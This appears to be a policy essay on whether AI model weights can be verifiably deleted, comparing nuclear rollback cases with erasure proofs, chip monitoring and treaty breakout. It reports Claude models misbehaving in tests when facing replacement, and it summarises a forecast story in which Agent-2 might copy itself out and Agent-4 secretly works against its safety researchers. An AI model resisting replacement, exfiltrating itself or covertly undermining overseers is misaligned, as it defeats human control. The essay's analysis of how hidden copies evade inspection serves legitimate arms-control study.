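Khan's network had more than fifty important members in several countries, according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. Three of them, the Swiss businessman Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, supplied goods and expertise for Libya's centrifuges. By June 2003 they were also working for the CIA, which paid them a million dollars through a front company.

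In 2004 Swiss investigators seized the family's papers and computers. The encrypted files included designs for warheads smaller and more advanced than the one in Libya. Albright writes that the warheads would have fitted on Iranian or North Korean missiles, and that Pakistani officials were shocked to realise the designs must have come from their own arsenal.

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the Tinners, including all copies, saying it wanted to keep the bomb plans out of the wrong hands. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a nuclear-armed state, which could have let Swiss prosecutors go on using them as evidence. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, found no specific threat at the time and concluded that destroying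 all the evidence was disproportionate. Albright and Rietz say the cabinet also hoped that destroying the material would end the prosecution and remove the evidence of the CIA's role.

Swiss officials destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The files totaled roughly 500 gigabytes, about a third of the size of Kimi K3's weights. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reported that the Swiss president announced the destruction on 23 May 2008.

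On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor looking through the archive of the federal prosecutor's office found a set they had missed: 39 binders from the case, some of which contained instructions for building nuclear weapons. According to *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), an annual report by the Swiss parliament's oversight committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte), the police had photocopied their final report and its attachments for their own use in 2006 and asked the prosecutors' office whether it wanted a set too. Someone there said yes without telling the prosecutor in charge. The office was short of space, so the binders went into a locked archive room and everyone forgot about them.

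| Copies | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| Originals, and the copies that officials managed to collect | Destroyed in early 2008 |
| Photocopies in the prosecutors' archive | Found in December 2008 |
| Copies sent to two federal courts during appeals | Missed by the destruction order |
| Material shared with other governments and the IAEA | Outside the scope of the order |
| Any files the Tinners stored elsewhere | Unknown |
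| Any copies held by Khan's other associates or customers | Unknown |

The prosecutors rebuilt their case from the surviving evidence, and the Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012. The justice ministry later destroyed the 58 rediscovered pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. But the Tinners had refused to say where else the designs might be, and Albright and Rietz wrote after the trial that people still suspected the Tinners of having some. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the files, and wondered how anyone could recover designs without knowing who had them. In its report on Libya, the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was electronic, which made it easier to spread.

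The Swiss case is the closest nuclear parallel to the problem of model weights. The government was searching its own offices, with full legal authority, for copies that its staff had made and had no wish to hide. It still overlooked 39 binders in a building that belonged to its own prosecutors. An inspector looking for a copy of a model would be searching another country for something the size of a pocket drive, which the owner might be trying to hide.

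The designs were less dangerous than weights would be in one respect, because anyone who had them still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. This is partly why governments could accept not knowing where all the copies were.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, only Russia and the United States had more nuclear weapons than Ukraine. NTI counts 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, between 2,650 and 4,200 shorter-range tactical weapons, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. Another NTI page, *Ukraine*, gives 1,240 warheads, probably because it leaves out the bombers' weapons. The missiles alone would have carried that many, with six warheads on each of the 130 SS-19s and ten on each of the 46 SS-24s.

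The tactical weapons went to Russia by mid-1992. Ukraine hesitated to give up the rest because it worried about Russia and wanted a fair deal, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. In January 1994 it agreed to send the strategic warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them. In return it would get compensation for their uranium, American help taking apart the missiles and bombers, and security assurances, as the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* explains.

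Those assurances are in the Budapest Memorandum, which Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed on 5 December 1994. The other three countries promised Ukraine that they would respect its independence and existing borders and not use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they were to take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

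The last strategic warheads left for Russia in 1996, and Ukraine had destroyed its missile silos by 2002. Kelley points out that there was no systematic international verification of the kind South Africa and Libya accepted. Verification was less necessary because Russia had inherited the Soviet military's records and would have noticed if any warheads were missing. American inspectors could check the missiles and silos under an existing arms treaty, but other countries largely had to trust Russia to dismantle the returned warheads.

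### Whether Ukraine could have used them

Ukraine had the warheads on its soil, but NTI says it never had operational control of them. The launch codes remained in Moscow, and keeping a nuclear force would have cost more than $1 billion a year, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Warheads also need regular maintenance and replacement parts, and Ukraine had no factory that made them.

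People who think Ukraine could have kept a deterrent reply that the codes were an obstacle it could have overcome. Ukrainian troops guarded the weapons, and Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. In a year or two, Ukraine's engineers might have bypassed the locks, or taken the warheads apart and reused the material. But they would have had to do this while Russia and the United States were pressing Ukraine to give up the weapons, and Russia might have attacked to stop them. Ukraine never seriously tried, so the argument can't be settled.

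Ukraine's position was a little like that of a thief who has a model's encrypted weights but not the key. Unlike the thief, Ukraine would have had to guard and maintain thousands of ageing weapons while it waited.

### Libya in 2011 and Ukraine after 2014

In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi that October. North Korea's government had already called Libya's disarmament deal a trick to weaken the country before an attack in a statement that March. It reacted furiously in 2018 when American officials proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea.

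Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to UNITED24 Media, some Ukrainian and American experts had warned from the start that the weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent against Russia. That view is now much more common in Ukraine. Liagusha, a historian, told the Kyiv Independent that giving up the weapons had been a mistake because nuclear weapons still protect a country's sovereignty. Polskie Radio reported that on the memorandum's 31st anniversary, in December 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine would not accept "empty pledges" again in a peace settlement.

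Libya gave up its nuclear program, Ukraine gave up the weapons on its territory, and both were later attacked. They are discouraging examples for a government deciding whether to give up a capability, though they don't show that disarmament caused the attacks. Libya was still years away from a bomb in 2003, and Ukraine might not have been able to use its weapons. South Africa is a more encouraging example because nobody attacked it and it regained its place in international politics, but it had stopped facing a serious military threat before it disarmed.

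A state that agreed to delete its most capable AI model would want something in return, and after what happened to Ukraine it would have good reason to doubt a written assurance. It could also keep a copy of the model as a hedge, which would be much easier than any hedge available to Ukraine.

### What made rollback possible

Inspectors in South Africa and Libya, and the Russian officers who received Ukraine's warheads, mostly dealt with objects they could count. They could check the devices, centrifuges and warheads against a list to see if any were missing. Documents were harder to account for. South Africa shredded its papers before inspectors could study them, and nobody can say how many copies of A. Q. Khan's weapon designs exist.

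Enriching uranium also leaves evidence, because it requires running a large plant for years. Even where South Africa's accounts did not add up, inspectors could turn to electricity bills and operating logs. Training a frontier model leaves similar evidence. Records of chips and electricity might show that a company had trained a model it had not declared, but inspectors could learn almost nothing from them about how many times someone had copied the model afterwards.

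Finally, rearming would have been slow and expensive. South Africa began commissioning its pilot plant at the end of 1974 and did not have enough uranium for one device until the second half of 1979. Technical problems then stopped production for almost two years. A state that broke its word would have needed a long time to rebuild such a plant, and others might have noticed. A state that has hidden a copy of a deleted model can run the model again within hours if it has the chips.

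If no copy survives, the state has to train the model again, which is expensive but becomes less so as training methods improve. Deleting a model therefore gives other countries less lasting protection than closing an enrichment plant, unless the state also gives up some of its chips.

Nuclear weapons are also a burden to keep, which was a reason for these governments to give them up, whereas storing a model's weights costs almost nothing.

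### Has anyone destroyed a frontier model?

No developer or state is publicly known to have destroyed a frontier model in a way that outsiders could verify. When companies retire a model, they stop offering it to customers but don't have to delete the weights. Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete much smaller systems. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, delete facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in writing, which does not prove that it happened.

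At least one leading developer has promised the opposite. In November 2025, in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic said that some users are attached to particular models and that researchers can learn from old ones. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and the company hoped that preserving weights would make such behavior less likely. It also thought that models might conceivably have interests of their own that deletion would harm.

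The commitment requires Anthropic to guard a growing collection of files for decades, although it has nothing to do with arms control and most of the models it covers will soon be far behind the frontier. The company also needs an accurate list of those files and their locations, which the Swiss government did not have for the Tinner papers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. A government could therefore order the company to delete a model, but would still need some way to tell whether it had deleted every copy.

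## Whether a state could prove it had deleted a model

Suppose two rival states have each trained a model that both now consider too dangerous to keep. They agree to delete the models and to let each other's inspectors watch. Technicians wipe the servers, and the inspectors certify the deletion. But either government could have hidden a copy of its model on a disk months earlier. Each suspects the other of having done so, which gives it a reason to keep a copy of its own.

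The inspectors might want to establish any of these claims:

- **Erasure:** this disk no longer holds the model.
- **Erasure of everything declared:** no disk on the state's list holds the model any longer.
- **Completeness:** the state has no copy that is missing from its list.

A state can prove that it has erased a copy of a model by letting inspectors feed the disk into a shredder. In principle, the same method works for a list of a hundred disks, though it takes longer. But shredding the listed disks provides no evidence about whether other copies exist elsewhere. The conclusion that outsiders cannot verify the dismantlement of a model is therefore mainly about whether they can confirm that the list includes every copy.

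### How inspectors could check a warhead without seeing it

Arms control researchers have spent decades on a related problem. Inspectors need to know that a warhead is real before technicians dismantle it, but the owner won't let them see the design. A detailed measurement of the warhead's radiation would show whether it is real, but would also reveal much about the materials inside and how they fit together.

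One answer is an information barrier, a sealed unit that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. In an attribute test, the light turns green if the object has agreed properties, such as more than a set mass of plutonium. In a template comparison, the unit checks the object against a reference warhead, which inspectors might pick at random from deployed missiles. Both countries have to trust the electronics, because the unit could secretly record the owner's design or be rigged to show inspectors a false result.

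In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method that avoids measuring the secret. It uses the idea of zero-knowledge proofs, with which cryptographers convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors, which count the neutrons that arrive. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the owner loads each detector beforehand with a count that cancels the pattern out. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector through a real warhead and 450 should reach the next, the owner preloads the first with 700 and the second with 550. After the test, every detector reads about 1,000. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, likens this to laying a photograph over its own negative, which leaves flat grey.

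An owner with a dummy warhead might preload the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object they are testing. Suppose the dummy lets 400 neutrons through and a real warhead lets through 300. To make both totals 1,000, the owner has to preload 600 in the dummy's set and 700 in the real warhead's. If the inspectors swap the sets, the dummy's total is 1,100 and the real warhead's is 900. A cheating owner has a 50% chance of passing one round and less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten.

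Researchers have since built a version that compares ordinary test objects. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes the system, which uses detectors with no electronics that anyone could tamper with.

All of this applies only to objects that the owner presents for inspection. If a state has 101 warheads and declares 100, inspectors will correctly find that all 100 are real, just as they would in an honest state. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way for states to track declared warheads without revealing sensitive data about them. Each state commits to its records in coded form and later proves statements about them. This would make it hard to alter the list undetected, but a state could still leave a warhead off the list at the start. In South Africa, inspectors had to check whether the declaration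 was complete by comparing the declared uranium with the records of the plant that made it.

Inspectors would probably find it easier to authenticate a model than a warhead. They could ask it questions and compare the answers with those it gave while it was in service. They could also check the file's digital fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents, against one the developer registered earlier. Confidential computing might let them do both without seeing the weights. It would be harder to check that no other copies remained, because copying a file leaves at most an entry in a log that the owner controls.

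### Proofs of secure erasure

Computer scientists have developed ways for a device to prove from a distance that it has wiped its own memory. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, call this a proof of secure erasure. A simple version has these steps:

1. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory.
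2. Nobody can compress random data, so the device has to overwrite everything else in order to store it.
3. The inspector asks a question that the device can answer only by using all of the random data.
4. If the answer is right, the memory was full of random data and had no room left for the model.

At 1 gigabit per second, filling a two-terabyte drive this way would take about four and a half hours. The inspector has to know how much memory the device really has, because an extra chip inside the case would invalidate the proof.

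The device could also cheat by passing the random data to another computer, which would work out the answer while the device kept the model. Most of these protocols therefore assume that the inspector has cut the device off from all other computers. Bursuc and colleagues designed three that don't need complete isolation, as long as the connection to the other computer is relatively slow. One of the protocols compared in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) saves computing time but erases only a small fraction of the memory, which would leave most of a model in place.

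### Certified deletion

Certified deletion deals with data that someone else is storing. Suppose Alice gives Bob an encrypted message and later wants proof that he has deleted it and couldn't read it even if he got the key. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain why such proof is impossible with an ordinary file. Bob can copy the encrypted file, delete one copy in front of Alice, and decrypt the other when he has the key.

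Their solution relies on the impossibility of perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. Alice stores the message in a series of quantum particles, which Bob can measure in either of two ways. One measurement, together with the key, reveals the message. The other produces a string of results that serves as a deletion certificate, and Alice can check parts of it because she prepared the particles. The second measurement destroys the information the first would have revealed, so Bob can't produce a convincing certificate and still read the message.

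More recent work tries to do this for a user who has no quantum equipment and communicates with a quantum server over an ordinary connection. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) points out that using an ordinary connection limits how strong the guarantee can be, since the record of messages "cannot be deleted". Anyone with unlimited computing power who kept the record might be able to reconstruct the data.

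### The copy made earlier

Neither technique can rule out a copy that the state made before the inspectors arrived. Suppose events happen in this order:

1. In January, a laboratory finishes training a model and stores the weights on disk A.
2. In February, an official copies them to disk B and locks it in a safe.
3. In March, the government signs the agreement.
4. In April, inspectors carry out a flawless proof of erasure on disk A.

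Now suppose that nothing happened in February. Disk A still holds the same weights in March, receives the same random data in April and gives the same answer. The inspectors see the same evidence in both cases, so they can't tell them apart. A better test of disk A would not help, because disk A contains no information about disk B.

Quantum storage would not let a state prove deletion either. The laboratory trains and runs its model on ordinary chips, so someone can copy the weights before they are stored in quantum form. A one-terabyte file would also need roughly 8 trillion quantum bits, far more than any quantum computer has.

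Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Barnett notes that even an honest developer makes many copies, because training runs on many chips at once and the developer repeatedly saves the weights. Tamper-proof logs might account for those copies, but a developer could still extract the weights by measuring signals that leak from its own hardware, much more easily than an outside spy could.

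*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few data centres from training onwards, with security that another country can check and that also guards against the owner's own staff. Inspectors would then know the file's whole history and have much better grounds for believing that no copy had left. This would require protection close to RAND's highest security level, and inspectors would have to be there before training began, so it would not work for a model that already exists.

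### When regulators order deletion

Companies have sometimes had to delete data or models, and the best-known case went badly. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users from a researcher whose quiz app had collected it. Facebook found out in 2015, demanded that everyone involved delete the data, and accepted written assurances that they had. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed, and one newspaper had seen some of the data. Facebook sent auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office only after these reports. The British data regulator asked the auditors to leave so that it could search the office itself.

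The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" improperly collected data (quoted in Mintz, 2024). By then the company had gone bankrupt. The FTC had previously let some companies keep the algorithms they built from such data, according to the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, and one commissioner called its 2021 order against the photo app Everalbum an important course correction. In 2022 the FTC made Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and its parent company pay $1.5 million and delete any models built on children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that such orders may become routine, even in cases that are not really about models.

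None of these orders proves that every copy was deleted. They may still work fairly well, because a company that lies risks fines and lawsuits, a court can make its employees testify, and an old photo-sorting model is seldom worth the risk. A government that hides a model faces no such court. It can also treat an employee as a traitor for reporting the hidden copy, and the model may be worth a great deal to it.

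### Checking what states do with their chips

Since inspectors can't find every file, most recent proposals have them watch the computers instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, focuses on accounting for AI chips, partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space. States would declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there were no undeclared large data centres.

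This last check raises the problem of completeness again, but for buildings full of expensive machines. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence.

| Source | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Owners might defeat them, and replacing insecure chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
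| Power meters and other sensors | Signs that chips did more work than the owner declared | Too imprecise to catch small amounts of work |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

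They interviewed 18 specialists and found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. They expect owners to be able to get round the technical checks until there is substantial progress. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to get better security features would cost about $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could start much sooner.

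Human sources are most useful for detecting large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on a secret project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would. If only three officials knew about a copy of the model on a disk in a safe, the same assumption would give a chance of about 3%, and the government could choose the three people it trusts most.

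*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, contains a full draft treaty along these lines. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Within 120 days, states would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor them. A country suspected of cheating would have 24 hours to open the site to inspectors.

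The draft's weakest part may be how it authorises these inspections. Every member of an executive council must consent to them, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would still have their spies.

The draft agreement does not depend on states deleting models. They could keep running existing models, including those whose weights developers have already published. Scher and colleagues want the agreement in force before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

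### A small hidden cluster

A state that had kept its disk and wanted to use the model secretly would need to run it in a data centre that other countries did not find. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily other countries could find data centres of different sizes. The table shows their estimates and how many jobs a data centre of each size could run at once with a model the size of Kimi K3. The job counts are based on GB300 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, running at the efficiency Nvidia measured in its tests.

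| Size, in H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Jobs at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 60,000 to 90,000 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 6,000 to 9,000 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 600 to 900 |
| Under 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Up to 60 to 90 |

The detection column is based on judgement rather than trials, but it is plausible at both ends of the range. Sixteen GB300s, enough for two or three dozen jobs, need roughly 30 kilowatts, about the average use of 25 American homes. A state could hide them in an office building. Five thousand would be harder to hide because they need around 10 megawatts, plus cooling equipment and staff.

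The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips applies to memory as well as speed. The sixteen H100s it allows have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is less than Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file. A state that wanted to run K3 quickly would have to break the rule, but it would need only twelve H200s, which other countries would be unlikely to notice. A one-terabyte model would fit within the limit. A state could run separate copies at many small sites, and would not need to connect them as it would for training.

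A small cluster could also change the model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, compared with two years to reach its higher limit for training a new one.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a few dozen jobs are dangerous. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly so that governments don't monitor ordinary people's computers. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. They think secure chips and network taps might catch such use on machines that inspectors know about, but they don't expect power meters or whistleblowers to catch it reliably. Barnett thinks a sufficiently dangerous model would force governments to monitor even very small clusters. That may be prohibitively difficult, so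 Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training such a model.

Checking chips could provide most of the assurance that verified deletion would if a model is dangerous mainly when many copies run at once, such as one that could automate a country's research. It would provide very little for a model that could help a small team design a pathogen.

The checks will also get harder as training methods improve, which is why the draft treaty restricts research into better methods. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread, but they don't think it can hold back a particular capability indefinitely.

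### Leaving the agreement

A state could also announce that it was leaving the agreement, take the hidden disk out of the safe and load the model in its declared data centres. Arms control specialists call this breakout, and they worry most about how long it takes, because other countries have only that long to respond.

| What the state still has | What it must do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
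| The disk and a working data centre | Load the weights | Hours |
| The disk and chips, but no large data centre | Build one | At least 4 months |
| A data centre, but no disk | Train the model again | Weeks or months |
| No disk, chips or chip industry | Rebuild the industry, then train | Possibly a decade or more |

Treaties usually try to slow this down by requiring notice. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Finke is mainly concerned with a country outside the agreement starting to catch up, and wants members to have time to leave and stay ahead of it. That reasoning assumes construction is the slow step, but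 a member with a hidden disk and a data centre already running would have nothing to build. It could ignore the notice period and load a file the size of K3 in about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their chips and chip factories, which would make breakout take far longer. They decided that the benefit did not clearly justify the loss, since inspectors could track the chips and make sure nobody trained a dangerous model on them. That judgement is much weaker if a dangerous model already exists and someone may have kept a copy. They also mention that the United States and China could install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's large clusters, possibly within hours. Each would have to trust the other not to use the switch in an ordinary quarrel.

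A halt in AI development would also make a hidden copy of a model more valuable. Open-weight models would normally catch up with the copied model within months, but if an agreement stopped everyone from training better models, it could remain among the most capable in the world for as long as the agreement lasted. Two governments negotiating a halt would be wise to assume that each has kept a copy, and to decide on that basis how many chips they can safely leave running.

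## Race-to-lead arguments and the assumption of secure weights

A government that expects its rival to keep a hidden copy of a model may give up on an agreement and try to stay ahead instead. Aschenbrenner reasons this way in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks any treaty on the most advanced AI would be unstable, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months, so he wants the United States and its allies to develop such AI first. But easy copying threatens a lead as well as a treaty, since the rival could steal the leader's best model.

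### The argument, premise by premise

The race-to-lead argument needs all of these claims to be true:

1. A country can get ahead of its rivals in AI.
2. It can stay ahead long enough to make use of the lead.
3. Being ahead makes it safer or more powerful.
4. It will use that position well.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that American companies were well ahead. He expected China to compete by building data centres faster and by stealing American methods. He noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total.

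His argument for the power of a lead concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expects it to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the technological advantage he credits to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. In a 100-hour ground campaign, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

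Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt this in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, because many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and hackers could not easily disable them. That answers only part of his argument. He also has in mind better missile defences and sensors that could find the quietest submarines, and claims about such weapons can't be tested until they exist.

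A lead also gives the leader time. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during it to make sure it could still control its systems, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He would have the United States use its lead to offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the benefits.

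The leader can stay ahead only if its rivals don't get the weights, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges in *Situational Awareness*. He grants that it would not have mattered much in 2024 if China had stolen GPT-4. He worries about the theft of the first model that can do AI research by itself, because secure data centres take years to build. If a company builds that model before its security is ready, its government will have to either carry on and probably let China steal the model, or wait for better security while its lead shrinks.

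Theft also weakens the claims about safety and good use. A leader can spend six months on extra testing only if its rival can't overtake it in that time. Even if the leader would use the model well, a thief might not. Aschenbrenner names Russia, Iran and North Korea as other countries that might steal the weights.

### A lead built on chips

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his argument on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He thought this temporary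 lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help make better AI systems.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the lead as a buffer that democracies would gain by denying China chips for a few years and could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He doesn't believe anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing AI.

He is more worried than Aschenbrenner about what the leader might do. He writes that democracies could turn AI against their own citizens, and he would forbid them to use it for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He also fears that a handful of people might control an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation. He counts AI companies, including his own, among the possible dangers.

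In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the United States to lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months. The paper estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026. In its hopeful scenario, American companies make a large advance in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The paper says Chinese companies have kept up through distillation and access to chips they are not supposed to have. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) likewise called access to chips and chip-making tools the most important factor the United States could control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

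Neither the paper nor Amodei's essay on DeepSeek discusses the theft of weights, though Anthropic's security standards show that it takes theft seriously. The omission matters to the argument because a thief doesn't need to do the training that a chip shortage makes difficult. The shortage would then limit only how many copies the thief could run.

Anthropic cites a study which found that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about 11 times as many copies. That would help a lot in automating research, but much less against a thief who needed only a few dozen copies.

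### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes such a theft in detail. It is a forecast written as a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The team later stressed that they did not know when AI would reach the levels they described. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but most of them thought it would probably take longer.

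By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese spies regularly collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but the weights are harder to steal. China's intelligence services think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They could take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk no longer being able to get in.

China waits before stealing a model from OpenBrain. In January 2027 the company has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research into better algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, partly because Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other computers and survive there. In February the company shows Agent-2 to American officials, and China's leaders order the theft.

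The file is about 3 terabytes. The thieves use an insider's access to copy it in pieces from several servers in under two hours, at an average of at least 3.3 gigabits per second. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the unusual transfer, but the weights still get out. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has moved many of its chips to a heavily protected site with no outside connections.

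DeepCent then has to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By August it is two months behind instead of six, but it still works at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and American companies together have 70%. By then OpenBrain has also built Agent-3, a better model that DeepCent doesn't have.

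The fall in OpenBrain's lead from six months to two exaggerates how much DeepCent has gained. In 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, so a six-month lead is worth 9 to 12 months of human research. Between June and August 2027 the research goes 10 to 25 times as fast, so a two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months. By that measure OpenBrain is further ahead after the theft than before, though it would presumably have been further ahead still if nobody had stolen Agent-2.

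The smaller gap in calendar time still affects what OpenBrain's managers dare to do. In the autumn, its safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and they want to stop using it. Others in the company answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on. As fiction, it can only illustrate the competitive pressure that Aschenbrenner had described a year earlier.

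### Why later models are harder to take

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the story's co-authors, explains the story's assumptions about security. It adapts RAND's security levels, defining each as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights within two months. The table shows Dean's forecast for OpenBrain.

| Date | Security level | Size of the best model's file |
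|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| December 2025 | 2 | 4 terabytes |
| December 2026 | 3 | 8 terabytes |
| April 2027 | 3 | 10 terabytes |
| August 2027 | 4 | 8 terabytes |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 terabytes |

File sizes of 8 to 10 terabytes don't match the story, in which Agent-2 takes up only 3 terabytes in February 2027. At the same speed, the thieves would need at most five to seven hours to copy the larger files, which would give the company more time to react but might not change the result. Dean expects files to shrink later in 2027 as AI finds more efficient ways to build models, so most of the extra protection for later models comes from the company's defences.

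The theft is the main reason those defences improve. The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and requires security clearances. In Dean's account, the number of people who know the company's latest methods falls from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 200 in August 2027. Wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy that month. After that, China can't steal another model and must train its own.

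This part of the story depends on OpenBrain noticing the theft. Dean asked ten participants in a security forecasting session how likely the US government was to learn within a month that a state had stolen a frontier model in 2027. Their average answer was 47%. Dean assumed a somewhat higher chance because the government in the story is paying closer attention. If OpenBrain had missed the theft, it would have had no special reason to tighten its security, and the thieves could have come back for Agent-3.

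Dean also draws on a November 2024 workshop in Berkeley, where 21 of 27 respondents thought a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Only six thought an entire AI project could reach SL5 in under six months, even with a government budget of more than $100 billion. These were small groups of people who had chosen to attend events on AI security and may have been more worried than other experts.

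The forecast is hard to check against 2026 because outsiders still have no agreed way to measure a company's security. Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 was already near SL3, well ahead of Dean's fictional company, but that level is not meant to stop the kind of state operation in the story. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson still thought American AI companies' defences were often too weak to keep out skilled state hackers.

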